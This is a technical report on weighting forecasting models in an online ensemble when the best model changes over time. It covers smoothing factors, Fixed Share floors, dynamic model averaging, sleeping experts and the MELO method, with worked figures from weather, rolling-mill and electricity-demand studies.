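The ensemble's total loss is 32.1 with η = 0.5 and 21.7 with η = 5, compared with 40 for equal weights and 20 for the best sequence. The higher sensitivity does better here only because the example has no noise.

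### What short memories cost

Real losses vary from round to round even when the models' quality doesn't change. If each loss has standard deviation σ, independently of the others, then the variance of the smoothed loss settles at

σ² · (1 − α)/(1 + α)

With α = 0.9, the moving average has variance σ²/19, the same as an average over a 19-round window. After the swap in the running example, the moving average changes its ranking in 6.6 rounds, while the window would take 9.5. However, data from the old regime affects the moving average for longer.

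Suppose now that each loss in the running example has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the gap between the models is still 0.2. If the noise is roughly normal and independent between the models, the formula gives the chance that the worse model has the lower smoothed loss in a given round. The last column gives the crossover time after a long first regime.

| α | Memory length | Standard deviation of the smoothed loss | Chance of the wrong ranking | Crossover time in rounds |
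|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.17 | 21% | 1 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.10 | 8% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.07 | 2% | 7 |
| 0.97 | 33 | 0.04 | under 0.01% | 23 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.02 | negligible | 69 |

The rankings in the fourth column depend heavily on the gap between the models. If the models differed by 0.05 instead of 0.2, α = 0.9 would rank them wrongly 30% of the time. The noise can also be lower or higher than the table assumes. Models often do badly in the same rounds, and these shared losses cancel when the models are compared. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' losses, the 2% error rate at α = 0.9 falls to about 0.2%. But if a model's bad rounds come in runs, smoothing removes less noise than the formula predicts.

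The best α depends on how often the models swap places. These rough estimates assume a rule that puts all the weight on the model with the lower smoothed loss, and they count both the rounds when it ranks the models wrongly and the rounds when it lags after a swap. If the models swap every 200 rounds, the excess loss over always using the better model is about 0.011 per round for α = 0.9 and 0.023 for α = 0.97. If they swap every 1,000 rounds, it is about 0.005 for both, slightly lower for α = 0.97. For α = 0.5, it is about 0.042 in either case, nearly all of it from noise.

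In *Discounted Online Convex Optimization*, Yang, Yang and Zhang (2025) use stock prediction to make the same point, that recent data deserve more weight when markets are volatile and a longer memory suits calm periods. Some methods run several memory lengths at once because the operator rarely knows in advance which period is coming.

*When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) tests smoothing factors from 0.5 to 0.99, in this report's notation, on simulated data with a sudden shift halfway through the stream. The experiment used an ensemble of five models and ten random seeds. Factors of 0.95 and above did best. With a factor of 0.5, the shortest memory tested, the ensemble missed 8.7% of the cases it should have flagged, which the paper attributes to "excessive weight volatility". A single sudden shift favours long memories, as in the tally above, so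 the result may not carry over to a stream that shifts often.

The sensitivity η determines how much damage a wrong ranking does. With α = 0.9 and η = 0.5, noise of this size keeps A's weight between about 0.63 and 0.82 two thirds of the time, so the ensemble changes little. With η = 5, almost all the weight moves to B in some of the rounds when B looks better by chance.

### ORCA's router

ORCA adapts large pretrained forecasting models that users can query but whose internals they cannot access. It trains a small linear model to predict the large model's errors. This gives two forecasts for every series, the original and a corrected version. A router then mixes them, with separate weights for each variable.

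The router applies the softmax rule above to smoothed absolute errors. By default it gives the new error a share of 0.2, so α is 0.8 in this report's notation and the memory length is 5 rounds. The temperature is 0.1, so η is 2.

Across five pretrained models, eight datasets and three forecast horizons, ORCA lowered the mean squared error by 6.3% on average. It helped in 90% of the 40 combinations of model and dataset. In the worst combination, the error rose by 3.3%, so the router did not always prevent the correction from doing harm.

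To measure the router's contribution, Dai and colleagues removed it and repeated the tests on six of the datasets. The average reduction in error fell from 6.51% to 5.23%, so the adaptive weights account for about a fifth of the gain and the learned correction for the rest. This comparison may not isolate the effect of the weighting, because ORCA also uses the average router weight when it trains the correction model. A low weight lets the correction model move further from its earlier predictions.

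They also tried a hard switch, which always picks the forecast with the lower error, using the same smoothed errors. It reduced the error by only 3.80%, less than ORCA achieved with no router. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the hard switch figure comes from a single horizon of 96 steps and the others are averages over three horizons. Still, the hard switch's weaker result fits the noise table. With a memory of 5 rounds, the lead changes often between two forecasts with similar errors, and a hard switch moves all the weight every time. The softmax keeps both forecasts in use when their errors are similar, so it also gains from averaging.

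ORCA's results changed little when Dai and colleagues varied α and the temperature around their defaults. However, one of ORCA's two forecasts is a correction of the other, and moving weight between such similar forecasts changes the combined prediction only slightly. A pool of very different models could be more sensitive to these settings.

### What a discounted rule guarantees

Hedge's guarantee concerns ordinary regret, which counts every round equally. Discounted regret is the natural measure for a rule that gives older losses less weight. It sums the differences between the ensemble's loss and the comparator's loss, multiplying the difference from k rounds ago by α^k.

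Chernov and Zhdanov prove a bound on this quantity with a small addition to the Hedge argument:

1. Start every model's weight at 1, so the average weight is 1. The weights stay unscaled in this proof.
2. In each round, raise every weight to the power α. This cannot push the average above 1, because x^α rises less and less steeply as x grows.
3. Multiply each weight by a factor that grows with the ensemble's loss minus the model's loss, less a small correction for noise. Hoeffding's inequality, which also appears in the Hedge proof, keeps the average at or below 1.
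4. Since the average of N weights is at most 1, no single weight can exceed N. The logarithm of a model's weight is η times the discounted regret against that model, minus the accumulated corrections, so the regret can't be large either.

With a suitable η and losses between 0 and 1, the discounted regret against any model is at most √(ln N / (1 − α)) after every round. Apart from a constant, this is Hedge's bound with the memory length, 1/(1 − α), in place of the number of rounds T. For two models, the bound is 2.6 when α = 0.9, where the largest possible discounted loss is 10, and 8.3 when α = 0.99, where the largest is 100.

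Yang, Yang and Zhang (2026) show in *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning Achieves Uniform Discounted Regret* that, against a fixed comparator, the discounted regret is a weighted average of the ordinary regrets over the last round, the last two rounds, and so on back to the start. The average length of these intervals is the memory length, or slightly shorter early in the stream. A low discounted regret therefore means that the ensemble has done well over recent stretches of about that length, though it may have done poorly long ago.

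Hedge's average regret per round shrinks towards zero, but the discounted rule's bound stays at 0.26 per round for α = 0.9, however long the stream runs. The rule's actual regret per round can also fail to shrink. If A stays better than B forever in the running example, then with α = 0.9 and η = 0.5, B keeps a weight of 0.27 and the ensemble loses 0.054 per round more than A alone. Over 1,000 rounds this adds up to 54, whereas Hedge with the same η would lose only about 1.4 more than A in total. Raising η shrinks B's weight, but with noisy losses the rule would then occasionally switch to B, and would keep doing so indefinitely.

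Dai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for ordinary regret. Their bound for ORCA's router contains a term proportional to (1 − α)·T, so the average regret approaches zero only if 1 − α shrinks as the stream grows, roughly like 1/√T. The router's memory would then keep getting longer, which defeats the purpose of forgetting. At ORCA's default settings, with errors between 0 and 1, the bound allows an average regret of about 0.45 per round. This bound is too loose to explain why the router works, so the evidence for it is experimental.

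### Dynamic model averaging

Statisticians arrived at discounted weights from Bayesian model averaging, which assumes that the same model is true throughout. Raftery and colleagues instead allow the true model to change over time. A full treatment would require the probability of switching from each model to every other, which is 289 numbers for a pool of 17 models. They avoid this with a forgetting factor. Before each new prediction, their method, dynamic model averaging, does the following:

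1. Raise each model's probability to the power α.
2. Add a very small constant, c, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1.

After the outcome arrives, Bayes' rule updates the probabilities. Without the constant, the log of the ratio between two models' weights is a discounted sum of their differences in log loss, so dynamic model averaging is discounted exponential weights with log loss. Because step 1 also shrinks the newest evidence, the sensitivity for the next prediction is α rather than 1. Lowering α shortens the memory and makes the weights more equal.

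Raftery and colleagues developed the method to predict the thickness of metal strip as it left the rollers of a cold rolling mill, a machine that thins the strip. The target tolerance was 10 microns, and measurements arrived 24 samples late. One strip about 750 metres long gave 19,058 samples. They used a forgetting factor of 0.99 and found that varying it from 0.97 to 0.995 made little difference.

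| Method | Mean squared error, samples 26–200 | Mean squared error, samples 201–19,058 |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the three original models | 77.5 | 20.7 |
| Averaging 3 models | 76.1 | 20.7 |
| Averaging 17 models | 68.9 | 20.6 |

One of the three original models was clearly the best, and its weight quickly rose close to 1. The other two occasionally regained some influence, so the collapse was not permanent. Averaging 17 models reduced the error by 11% in the unstable early period and by almost nothing afterwards. The team suggests that simpler models helped early on, before there was enough data to estimate the complex ones well. For most of the strip, the method's benefit was that nobody had to know in advance which model was best.

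One of their simulations shows how a forgetting rule behaves when nothing changes. The same model generated all 19,058 samples with constant coefficients, yet it had the highest weight only 73% of the time. This mattered little because three of the rival models contained the true one as a special case and so made nearly the same predictions, while the 13 models that were wrong had little weight throughout.

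Forgetting made a much larger difference on a stream with frequent jumps. *A loss discounting framework for model averaging and selection* (Bernaciak and Griffin, 2022) reports a simulation of a series whose average level jumped between −1, 0 and 1 at irregular times over about 2,000 rounds. Each of 20 forecasters assumed a fixed level between −2 and 2, so none was right throughout. Plain Bayesian averaging quickly converged on the wrong forecaster and averaged a log score of −4.34 (higher is better). Dynamic model averaging, which uses forgetting, scored −0.50.

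Bernaciak and Griffin chose a forgetting factor of 0.5 using the first 250 rounds, which gives a memory of only 2 rounds, compared with 100 for the rolling mill. The jumps in the series were about three times as large as the noise, so a couple of rounds were enough to tell the forecasters apart. Bernaciak and Griffin also found that the score varied strongly with the forgetting factor, whereas the rolling mill had one consistently good model, so the speed at which the weights adapted hardly mattered.

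Even a short memory can fail without the small constant c. Yusupova, Pavlidis and Pavlidis (2019), in *Adaptive Dynamic Model Averaging with an Application to House Price Forecasting*, combined three models with known, fixed predictions and generated 100 rounds of data from each in turn. Without c, a forgetting factor of 0.99 kept practically all the weight on the first model for all 300 rounds. A factor of 0.9 adapted to the first change but not the second, because the computer had already rounded the third model's weight to zero.

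This happens because log loss has no upper limit. The third model very confidently predicted values close to −2.5, so its expected log loss was almost 90 higher per round on data from the first model, which centred on 1. With α = 0.9, the discounted deficit would level off near 880, and e^(−880) is too small for standard number formats. If a program stored the discounted losses instead of the weights, the third model would take the lead about 25 rounds after the second change. This is longer than the 7 rounds in the running example because the old gap was far larger than the new one.

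When Yusupova and colleagues then added the constant, with c = 10^−20, the weights followed both changes for every forgetting factor, although with a factor of 0.99 the first model's weight took about 50 rounds to fall noticeably below 1. With the larger constant that Raftery and colleagues recommend, 0.001 divided by the number of models, the weights responded to the first change faster with a factor of 0.99 than they had with 0.9 and the smaller constant. However, they also fluctuated much more while the data were stable. In this example, the constant mattered at least as much as the forgetting factor.

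## Floors and weight sharing: keeping a weak model recoverable

Smoothing keeps a model recoverable by gradually reducing the influence of its old losses. A weight floor does this more directly by preventing the model's weight from falling below a set minimum, whatever its record. The small constant in dynamic model averaging is such a floor.

### Fixed Share

Herbster and Warmuth designed the standard rule, Fixed Share, for streams in which the best model changes a limited number of times. Each round has two steps:

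1. **Loss update.** Update the weights exactly as in Hedge.
2. **Share update.** Take a fraction σ of every model's weight and spread the total evenly over all N models: new w_i = (1 − σ)·w_i + σ/N.

Here σ is the share rate, not the standard deviation. With σ = 0 the rule is Hedge, and with σ = 1 the weights are equal in every round. For σ between 0 and 1, no weight can fall below σ/N.

In the running example, with η = 0.5 and σ = 0.01, B's weight falls from 0.5 and settles at 5.0%. That is ten times the guaranteed minimum of 0.5%, because B is only slightly worse than A and loses little weight per round. The weight settles where the share B receives balances what it loses, at roughly

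w ≈ (σ/N) / (1 − (1 − σ)·e^(−η·gap))

where the gap is the difference in loss per round. After the swap, B overtakes A in 24 rounds, against 100 under Hedge. The ensemble's total loss is 27.9, compared with 40.1 for Hedge and 32.1 for smoothing with α = 0.9 and the same η.

### How long recovery takes and what a floor costs

Once a weak model becomes the better one, the ratio of its weight to the leader's grows by a factor of e^(η·gap) per round. If it starts from weight w and the leader has the rest, the ratio starts at w/(1 − w) and has to reach 1. That takes about

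ln((1 − w)/w) / (η·gap) rounds.

For w = 0.05, η = 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, the formula gives 29 rounds. Fixed Share needs only 24 because it keeps adding to B's weight during the recovery. For B's weight under Hedge at the swap, the formula gives the same 100 rounds as before.

The floor costs something in every round when the ranking does not change. Each of the N − 1 weaker models holds at least w_min that would be better placed on the leader, so a floor costs at most about (N − 1)·w_min·gap per round, where the gap is that of the worst model. For the two models of the running example:

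| Floor | Rounds to recover | Cost per 1,000 stable rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 20 |
| 5% | 29 | 10 |
| 1% | 46 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 69 | 0.2 |
| 0.01% | 92 | 0.02 |

Recovery time depends on the logarithm of the floor, while the extra loss the floor causes is proportional to its size. Making the floor ten times smaller cuts that loss by a factor of ten and adds only about 23 rounds to the recovery. So even a tiny floor is much better than none, at least when the first regime lasts a long time.

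The best floor depends on how often the ranking changes. Adding up the extra loss over one recovery gives about ln(1/w_min)/η. The gap drops out, since a larger gap makes each slow round more expensive but shortens the recovery in the same proportion. If the ranking changes every S rounds, the total extra loss per regime is then roughly

ln(1/w_min)/η + (N − 1)·w_min·gap·S

which is smallest at w_min = 1/((N − 1)·η·gap·S). With the running example's η and gap, the best floor is about 5% if the models swap every 200 rounds, 1% if they swap every 1,000 and 0.1% if they swap every 10,000.

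A higher sensitivity also speeds up recovery. With η = 5 and σ = 0.01, B's weight settles at only 0.8% but overtakes A's in 5 rounds. As with smoothing, this also makes the weights more sensitive to noise.

### The guarantee against a changing best model

Hedge competes with the best single model, and Fixed Share with the best sequence of models. The argument is easiest with log loss and η = 1, where Hedge is Bayesian model averaging. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2013) describes Fixed Share as a Bayesian average too, but over sequences of models. A sequence drawn from the prior starts with a random model and, before each later round, switches to a new random one with probability σ. There are N^T such sequences, but the two steps above compute their Bayesian average with only N weights.

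A sequence with k switches has a prior probability of at least (1/N)^(k+1) · σ^k · (1 − σ)^(T−1−k). The Bayesian average loses at most minus the logarithm of that number more than the sequence does, so

regret ≤ (k + 1)·ln N + k·ln(1/σ) + (T − 1 − k)·ln(1/(1 − σ))

The first term is the price of choosing a model for each of the k + 1 segments, and the other two are the price of not knowing when the switches come. The right side is smallest at σ = k/(T − 1), the actual frequency of switches. Robinson and Herbster (2021), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory*, give the resulting bound as at most

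(k + 1)·ln N + k·ln((T − 1)/k) + k

For 11 models, 1,000 rounds and three switches, this bound is about 30. The plain Bayesian average has a bound of 2.4, but only against the best single model. For other losses between 0 and 1, the regret bound is the earlier three-term expression divided by η, plus the ηT/8 term from Hedge. In the running example, this bound is 28.5, and the actual regret against the best sequence is 7.9.

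Nobody knows k in advance, so the chosen σ may be wrong. Koolen and de Rooij bound the penalty for a wrong σ, and the bound grows in proportion to the length of the stream. If the best rate in hindsight is 0.001 and the operator uses 0.01, the penalty is at most 6.7 per 1,000 rounds. If the best rate is 0.01 and the operator uses 0.001, the penalty is at most 14 per 1,000 rounds. By this measure, it is safer to share somewhat too much than too little.

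The operator can also learn the share rate from the data. Bousquet, in *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms*, shows that automatic tuning adds no more loss than estimating a coin's bias from its tosses, an amount that grows only with the logarithm of T. But his method needs memory proportional to N·T, which is awkward for a service that runs indefinitely. Koolen and de Rooij also discuss share rates that shrink over time. These keep sharing from adding loss indefinitely once the stream stops changing, but they also lower the floor, so each later recovery takes a little longer.

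Herbster and Warmuth proposed a second rule, Variable Share, for losses that never exceed 1. Each model gives up weight according to its loss in the round, so a model with no loss gives up nothing. Their bound for this rule depends on the total loss of the best sequence of models instead of the length of the stream, which can be much larger. Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, suggest a cruder version in which the ensemble shares weight only each time its own accumulated loss reaches 1, since there has probably been no change if the ensemble is predicting well.

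### Floors on the stored weights and on the output

A program can also impose a hard minimum, w_min, on each weight. After the loss update, it raises every weight below w_min to w_min and scales the others down in proportion, repeating this if the scaling pushes another weight below the minimum. The method goes back to *Tracking the Best Linear Predictor* (Herbster and Warmuth, 2001), which moves the weights back into a permitted region after each round. With a minimum of σ/N, it has the same regret bound as Fixed Share.

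The hard minimum has no effect in rounds when every weight is above it, whereas Fixed Share shifts some weight in every round. This matters if changing the weights costs money, as in Robinson and Herbster's example of an investment portfolio, where each model is a stock and every shift in weight is a trade with a fee. They prove a guarantee that favours the hard minimum when such costs are included.

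Where the program applies the floor matters much more than which of the two it uses. It can put the floor on the stored weights, the ones that enter the next round's loss update. Or it can calculate Hedge weights from the full cumulative losses, apply a floor to them just before making the prediction, and leave the losses as they were. Both methods keep every model visible in the ensemble. In the running example with η = 0.5, B's weight then develops as follows:

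| After round | Output floor, 5% | Stored floor, 5% | Fixed Share, σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 110 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 124 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 130 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 150 | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Here the output floor gives each model 5% and divides the remaining 90% according to the Hedge weights. The columns look identical at the swap, but with the output floor, B still has to make up its full cumulative deficit, as under Hedge. The ensemble's total loss is 40.1, the same as with no floor, compared with 28.4 for the stored floor.

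This mistake is easy to make because storing cumulative losses is also the standard way to keep small weights from rounding to zero. A program that stores losses can still have a real floor if, after every round, it resets each model's stored loss to −ln(w_i)/η, where w_i is the raised weight.

An output floor preserves some of the benefit of averaging while one model dominates. If the operator learns only the loss of the model it used, a floor on the chance of using each model means the operator still learns about all of them. An output floor also does less harm in a rule that smooths its losses, because smoothing already limits the deficit a weak model can build up. EARCP is one such rule, and it combines smoothed performance, agreement between models and a floor.

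### Bringing back a formerly good model faster

Fixed Share gives every weak model the same σ/N, whether it was the best for months or has never been any good. This hardly matters in a pool of two or ten models, but in a very large pool σ/N is tiny, and a model that has led before should start its recovery from a higher weight.

Bousquet and Warmuth changed the share update to provide one. Their rule adds the fraction σ from a mixture of the ensemble's own past weights instead of from equal weights:

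new w_i = (1 − σ)·w_i + σ·(average of model i's past weights)

The simplest version takes a plain average of the weights from all earlier rounds, which requires storing only one more number per model. Another version gives recent weights more influence and has a better bound, but needs more storage. The two performed essentially the same in the experiments.

The test of the new rule used artificial data with 20,000 models and 1,400 rounds, divided into seven segments of 200. Three models took turns being the best, in the order 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2. The best model in each segment had an expected squared error of 0.0075 per round, and all the others had 0.083. Plain exponential weights settled on model 1 in the first segment and stayed on it. Fixed Share recovered after every switch, with about the same extra loss each time. The new rule lost less than Fixed Share whenever the best model had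 led before.

The recovery formula shows why. With σ = 6/1,399, the best rate for six switches, Fixed Share guarantees a model a weight of only about 2 in 10 million, from which it needs roughly 100 rounds to recover at η = 2. The new rule gives a model that has led for half of the past rounds a weight of about 2 in 1,000, from which it needs roughly 40 rounds to recover.

The same arithmetic explains a failure they report. Fixed Share did worse than plain exponential weights when the best model alternated, with one best for 200 rounds and then another for 50. In 50 rounds, the second model's weight can grow by a factor of about 2,000 relative to the rest, but it needed a factor of several million to take the lead. Under the new rule, each short segment left that model's weight slightly higher than the one before had, and after five of them it could take the lead before the segment ended.

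In a longer test, ten models took turns as the leader over three cycles. Fixed Share did slightly better than the method that remembers past leaders during the first cycle, when every leader was new. Bousquet and Warmuth also set the parameters to their best values using the true number of switches, so an operator, who won't know that number, should expect smaller gains.

For small pools, the theoretical case for such rules is weak. With 11 models, 1,000 rounds and ten switches among three of the models, their best bound before Robinson and Herbster's work is 125, compared with 82 for Fixed Share (both for log loss). Their bound has a smaller term for identifying the models, but it counts the timing of each switch twice. With 500,000 models, 4,000 rounds and 40 switches among five of them, their bound is lower, at 564 compared with 762 for Fixed Share. Robinson and Herbster's method reduces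 the double counting, and they show that its bound is better than Fixed Share's however many of the switches go to new models, provided the pool is large enough.

### Models that count only under stated conditions

A floor works when a change lasts longer than the model's weight takes to recover. It doesn't suit a model that is excellent for three days and then poor for a month, like the low quantile forecasts at Chamonix. Pfitzner and colleagues also tried Fixed Share on the Météo-France temperatures. It put more weight on the quantiles but added noise compared with all the rules in the first part of their study. They argue that Fixed Share suits abrupt changes that last, and that it is unrealistic to expect a very bad forecast to become very good for a long period.

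The second part of the study addresses this with sleeping experts, models that take part only in certain rounds. In earlier applications to electricity demand, the conditions for taking part, such as holidays or winter, were known in advance. For temperatures, the operator has to predict when a biased forecast will be useful.

The stations and models are the same as in the first part, with 18 forecast horizons and 1,253 daily rounds. Seven of the eleven models are always active. The 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% quantiles are inactive by default, and each round works as follows:

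1. A set of boosted decision trees predicts the error that BOA would make without the four biased quantiles. It uses, among other things, the spread between the forecasts and how well each forecast matched the first temperature reading of the day.
2. If the predicted error is at least 0.5°C too warm, the 10% and 30% quantiles become active. If it is at least 0.5°C too cold, the 70% and 90% quantiles do.
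3. BOA combines the active models, rescaling their weights to sum to 1.
4. For the weight update, the rule treats each inactive model as if it had predicted the same as the ensemble. Its loss then equals the ensemble's, so it neither gains nor loses ground.

Step 4 removes the cause of the failure at Chamonix. The low quantiles no longer build up a deficit on ordinary days, and their record covers only the days for which the trees selected them. If the trees select them at the wrong times, their weights fall, which limits the damage from a bad predictor.

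| | Typical error | Largest 5% of errors exceed |
|---|---|---|
| BOA | 1.24°C | 2.53°C |
| BOA with sleeping experts | 1.21°C | 2.46°C |
| Best fixed mix in hindsight | 1.23°C | 2.50°C |

The gain was small on average and statistically significant for 36% of the combinations of station and horizon. The new version was significantly better than the best fixed mix for 31% of them, which plain BOA never achieved, and significantly worse for 23%. Large errors did not generally decrease at four stations in the south of France.

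The gains were larger where they mattered most. For the 48-hour forecast at Chamonix, the typical error fell from 1.68°C to 1.54°C. During the cold spell of December 2021, the trees always activated the right pair of quantiles. For November and December temperatures within a degree of freezing, where forecasters must decide between rain and snow, the error fell from 1.45°C to 1.29°C.

This result came from a mediocre predictor. The trees scored 0.23 on a scale where random guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. Pfitzner and colleagues calculated that perfect activation would have reduced the typical error to 1.08°C, and perfect forecasts from the activated models would have reduced it to 0.89°C, so they see more room for improvement in the biased models than in the trees. But the 0.89°C figure is based on an ensemble with no error whenever a quantile is active, a much more generous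 assumption than a perfect trigger, so the comparison is weak evidence about where to focus effort.

### Removing weak models and adding new ones

All of these methods keep every model running, which can take a lot of compute. In another family of methods, the models are copies of one learning algorithm that started at different points in the stream. When the ensemble is doing badly, it adds a new copy and often deletes an old one to make room.

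*Dynamic Weighted Majority* (Kolter and Maloof, 2007) lowers a model's weight when it makes a mistake, deletes the model when its weight falls below a threshold, and adds a new one when the whole ensemble is wrong. Across thirty datasets, it beat an unweighted ensemble of fixed size and single learners that only update gradually. The default settings in scikit-multiflow, a Python library for data streams, halve the weight at a mistake, delete models with weights below 0.01, and apply all these changes once every 50 rounds. Seven halvings reduce a weight of 1 to about 0.008, so a model with seven more counted mistakes than the leader is deleted.

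The same pair had earlier published AddExp, a version with guarantees, in *Using Additive Expert Ensembles to Cope with Concept Drift* (2005). It adds a new model after every mistake the ensemble makes, with a weight equal to a fixed fraction of the total. If each mistake halves a model's weight and the fraction is 10%, then after a change the ensemble makes at most about 4.3 times as many mistakes as a model trained only on the new data, plus 14. No choice of settings can bring the multiplier below 2, so if the fresh model is wrong 20% of the time, the bound still allows the ensemble to be wrong at least 40% of the time.

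Dynamic Weighted Majority gives a new model as much weight as the current leader. This lets new models take over quickly, but in noisy data they can do so before they have learned anything. AddExp's fraction directly controls how much weight a new model starts with.

On a noisy test with four successive patterns over 2,000 rounds, AddExp created 385 models on average. Kolter and Maloof compared two ways of limiting the number. Deleting the oldest model preserves the guarantee if the limit is high enough, but on a stable stream the oldest model has seen the most data and is usually the most valuable. Deleting the model with the lowest weight has no guarantee but worked well:

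| Maximum number of models | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No limit | 87.34% |
| 20 | 87.27% |
| 10 | 87.08% |

This is not strong evidence that pruning is harmless, because none of the four patterns ever came back. Deleting a model hurts only if the data it learned from become relevant again. The ensemble then has to train a replacement from scratch, and no weighting rule can shorten that training.

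Some methods keep old models for this reason. Zhao, Cai and Zhou (2018), in *Handling Concept Drift via Model Reuse*, store models from earlier parts of the stream and reset all weights to equal whenever a detector signals a change. The reset removes any deficit a model has built up, so if an old pattern returns, the matching model can regain the lead quickly. But the method deletes the oldest model once the pool is full, and it adds a new one after a fixed maximum number of rounds even if the detector signals no change. With room for ten models and a maximum of 30 days between additions, it can delete last winter's model before the next winter.

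Shalizi, Klinkner and colleagues (2011), in *Adapting to Non-stationarity with Growing Expert Ensembles*, never delete a model. At regular intervals they add one fitted only to recent data, so the pool ranges from a model covering the whole history to one covering only the latest stretch. They combine the pool with Fixed Share, and the regret bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. In their example on quarterly US economic growth from 1947 to 2010, they added a model every four years.

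Floors are easy to maintain for sixteen models but become a problem in a pool as large as AddExp's. If each of 385 models had a floor of 0.1%, the floors would take up 38% of the total weight. Floors of 0.001% would take up only 0.4%, but in the running example a model starting from that floor would need about 115 rounds to catch up, longer than under Hedge with no floor.

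## Running several memory lengths at once

The best smoothing factor and share rate both depend on how often the stream changes. Operators don't know this frequency in advance, and it may change midway through the stream. They can instead run several memory lengths in parallel and weight each according to its losses.

### The trade-off behind the best memory length

Wang and colleagues work out the trade-off for a combiner, a rule that fits the models' weights by regression on recent rounds. Let d be the number of weights it fits, T the number of rounds and h its memory length. The ideal weights may move during the stream, and P is the total distance they travel. If the forecasts, outcomes and fitted weights all stay within fixed limits, the combiner's total loss exceeds that of the ideal moving weights by at most about

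C₁ · dT/h + C₂ · h · P

plus smaller terms. C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the scale of the data.

The first term is the estimation error from finite memory. The combiner estimates d weights from roughly h rounds of data, which adds a loss proportional to d/h in each of the T rounds. The second term is the loss from adapting slowly when the ideal weights move. Data from before the move keep influencing the combiner for about h rounds, so each unit of movement adds a loss proportional to h.

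A longer memory lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is smallest where its derivative, −C₁dT/h² + C₂P, equals zero:

h* = √(C₁dT / (C₂P))

At this length the two terms are equal. If the ideal weights never move, P is zero and the longest memory is best. With eight weights, 746 rounds and both constants set to 1 for illustration, h* is 77 if the ideal weights move a total distance of 1, and 24 if they move 10. Nobody knows P until the stream ends, and a single P for the whole stream doesn't distinguish calm periods from turbulent ones.

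The memory length only needs to be roughly right, however. A memory twice or half as long as h* raises the sum of the two terms by 25%, while one ten times too long raises it about fivefold. A few memory lengths, each a fixed multiple of the one before, can therefore cover a wide range with little increase in that sum.

### How MELO works

Wang and colleagues built a method called MELO on this idea and tested it on the French electricity data, with the seven models described earlier. Each day goes as follows:

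1. The seven models make their forecasts.
2. Sixteen combiners each multiply the seven forecasts by their own fitted weights and add a constant. Each combiner chose these eight numbers by least squares on past days, discounting older days with its own smoothing factor α.
3. MLpol, with the gradient trick, averages all 23 candidates: the seven raw forecasts and the sixteen combined ones.
4. When the actual demand arrives, the combiners refit and MLpol updates its weights.

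Fifteen of the sixteen combiners have memory lengths from 20 to 5,000 days, each about 1.5 times the one before, and the sixteenth has no forgetting. Forgetting happens only inside the combiners, since MLpol still adds up evidence from the first day.

A combiner's weights may be negative and need not sum to 1, which lets it correct errors that all the models share. Suppose two models forecast 55 and 60 when the truth is 50. Non-negative weights that sum to 1 always give a forecast between 55 and 60, but weights of 2 and −1 give exactly 50. If both models forecast 55, those weights also give 55, and adding a constant of −5 corrects the error. The constant matters most after a sudden drop in demand, when models trained on earlier years may all forecast too high.

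The drawback is that a combiner's forecast can land far outside the range of the models' forecasts. The regression can also produce large weights of opposite sign when the models are very similar. In the French test the fitted weights stayed moderate. The square root of the sum of their squares peaked at 1.69 near the start of the lockdown and later settled at around 0.5 to 0.7 for most combiners. Keeping the raw forecasts in the pool adds protection, because MLpol's guarantee then covers the best raw model as well as the best combiner. The extra candidates also loosen that guarantee, because MLpol's regret bound grows with the square root of the pool size. Going from 7 candidates to 23 raises the bound by a factor of 1.8.

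### The French electricity test

The models were trained on data from 2012 to 2018 and stayed fixed for the 746 test days, from January 2019 to January 2021. The table gives the typical error in megawatts.

| Method | Before lockdown (441 days) | Lockdown (56 days) | After (249 days) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single raw model | 946.6 | 3,201.3 | 1,076.2 | 1,298.3 |
| MLpol on the seven raw models | 690.5 | 2,452.7 | 907.0 | 1,004.0 |
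| Best single combiner, chosen in hindsight | 657.9 | 1,168.3 | 585.4 | 687.5 |
| MLpol on the sixteen combiners | 653.9 | 1,073.6 | 584.1 | 673.2 |
| MELO | 623.1 | 1,086.1 | 579.3 | 655.8 |

MELO's overall error was 35% lower than that of MLpol run on the raw models alone, and 56% lower during the lockdown. The best fixed mix of all 23 candidates had about 9% more total squared error than MELO.

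The best memory length was about 1,000 days before the lockdown, 44 days during it and 3,400 days afterwards. MLpol's weights moved accordingly. The five most elaborate raw models (the two kinds of boosted trees, the additive model and the two neural networks) held 41% of the weight before the lockdown and 2% during it. During the lockdown, combiners with memories under 100 days had 44% of the weight, those between 100 and 1,000 days had 30%, and the slower ones had 14%. The simplest raw model, which repeats the previous day's value, rose from 0.5% to 9.7%. After the lockdown, the medium memory lengths dominated, and the five elaborate models recovered to only 12%.

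MLpol could shift so quickly without discounting past losses, probably because the linearised loss is proportional to the ensemble's error, so one day with a huge error moves the weights as much as many ordinary days.

Most of MELO's gain came from the combiners themselves, and much less came from having several memory lengths. On its own, each of the fifteen combiners that forget had an overall error between 687 and 751, so even the worst choice of memory length was far better than weighting the raw models. Running all of them together with the raw models gave an error 32 lower than the best single combiner and 96 lower than the worst. The difference of 32 was not statistically significant over the whole test, although it was significant both before and during the lockdown. This comparison is demanding, because an operator could not have picked the best combiner in advance.

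The combiner with a nominal memory of 5,000 days had an error of 1,446 during the lockdown, while the one that never forgets had 3,212. Forgetting can hardly explain such a large difference, because with a memory of 5,000 days, a day from a year earlier still counts 93% as much as the newest. The difference probably comes from a second adjustment, in which the program adds a small amount after each round to its estimate of how uncertain the fitted weights are. This addition keeps the weights able to change, and it is zero for the combiner that never forgets. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the memory lengths as an ordering from fast to slow and warn against reading them as exact numbers of days.

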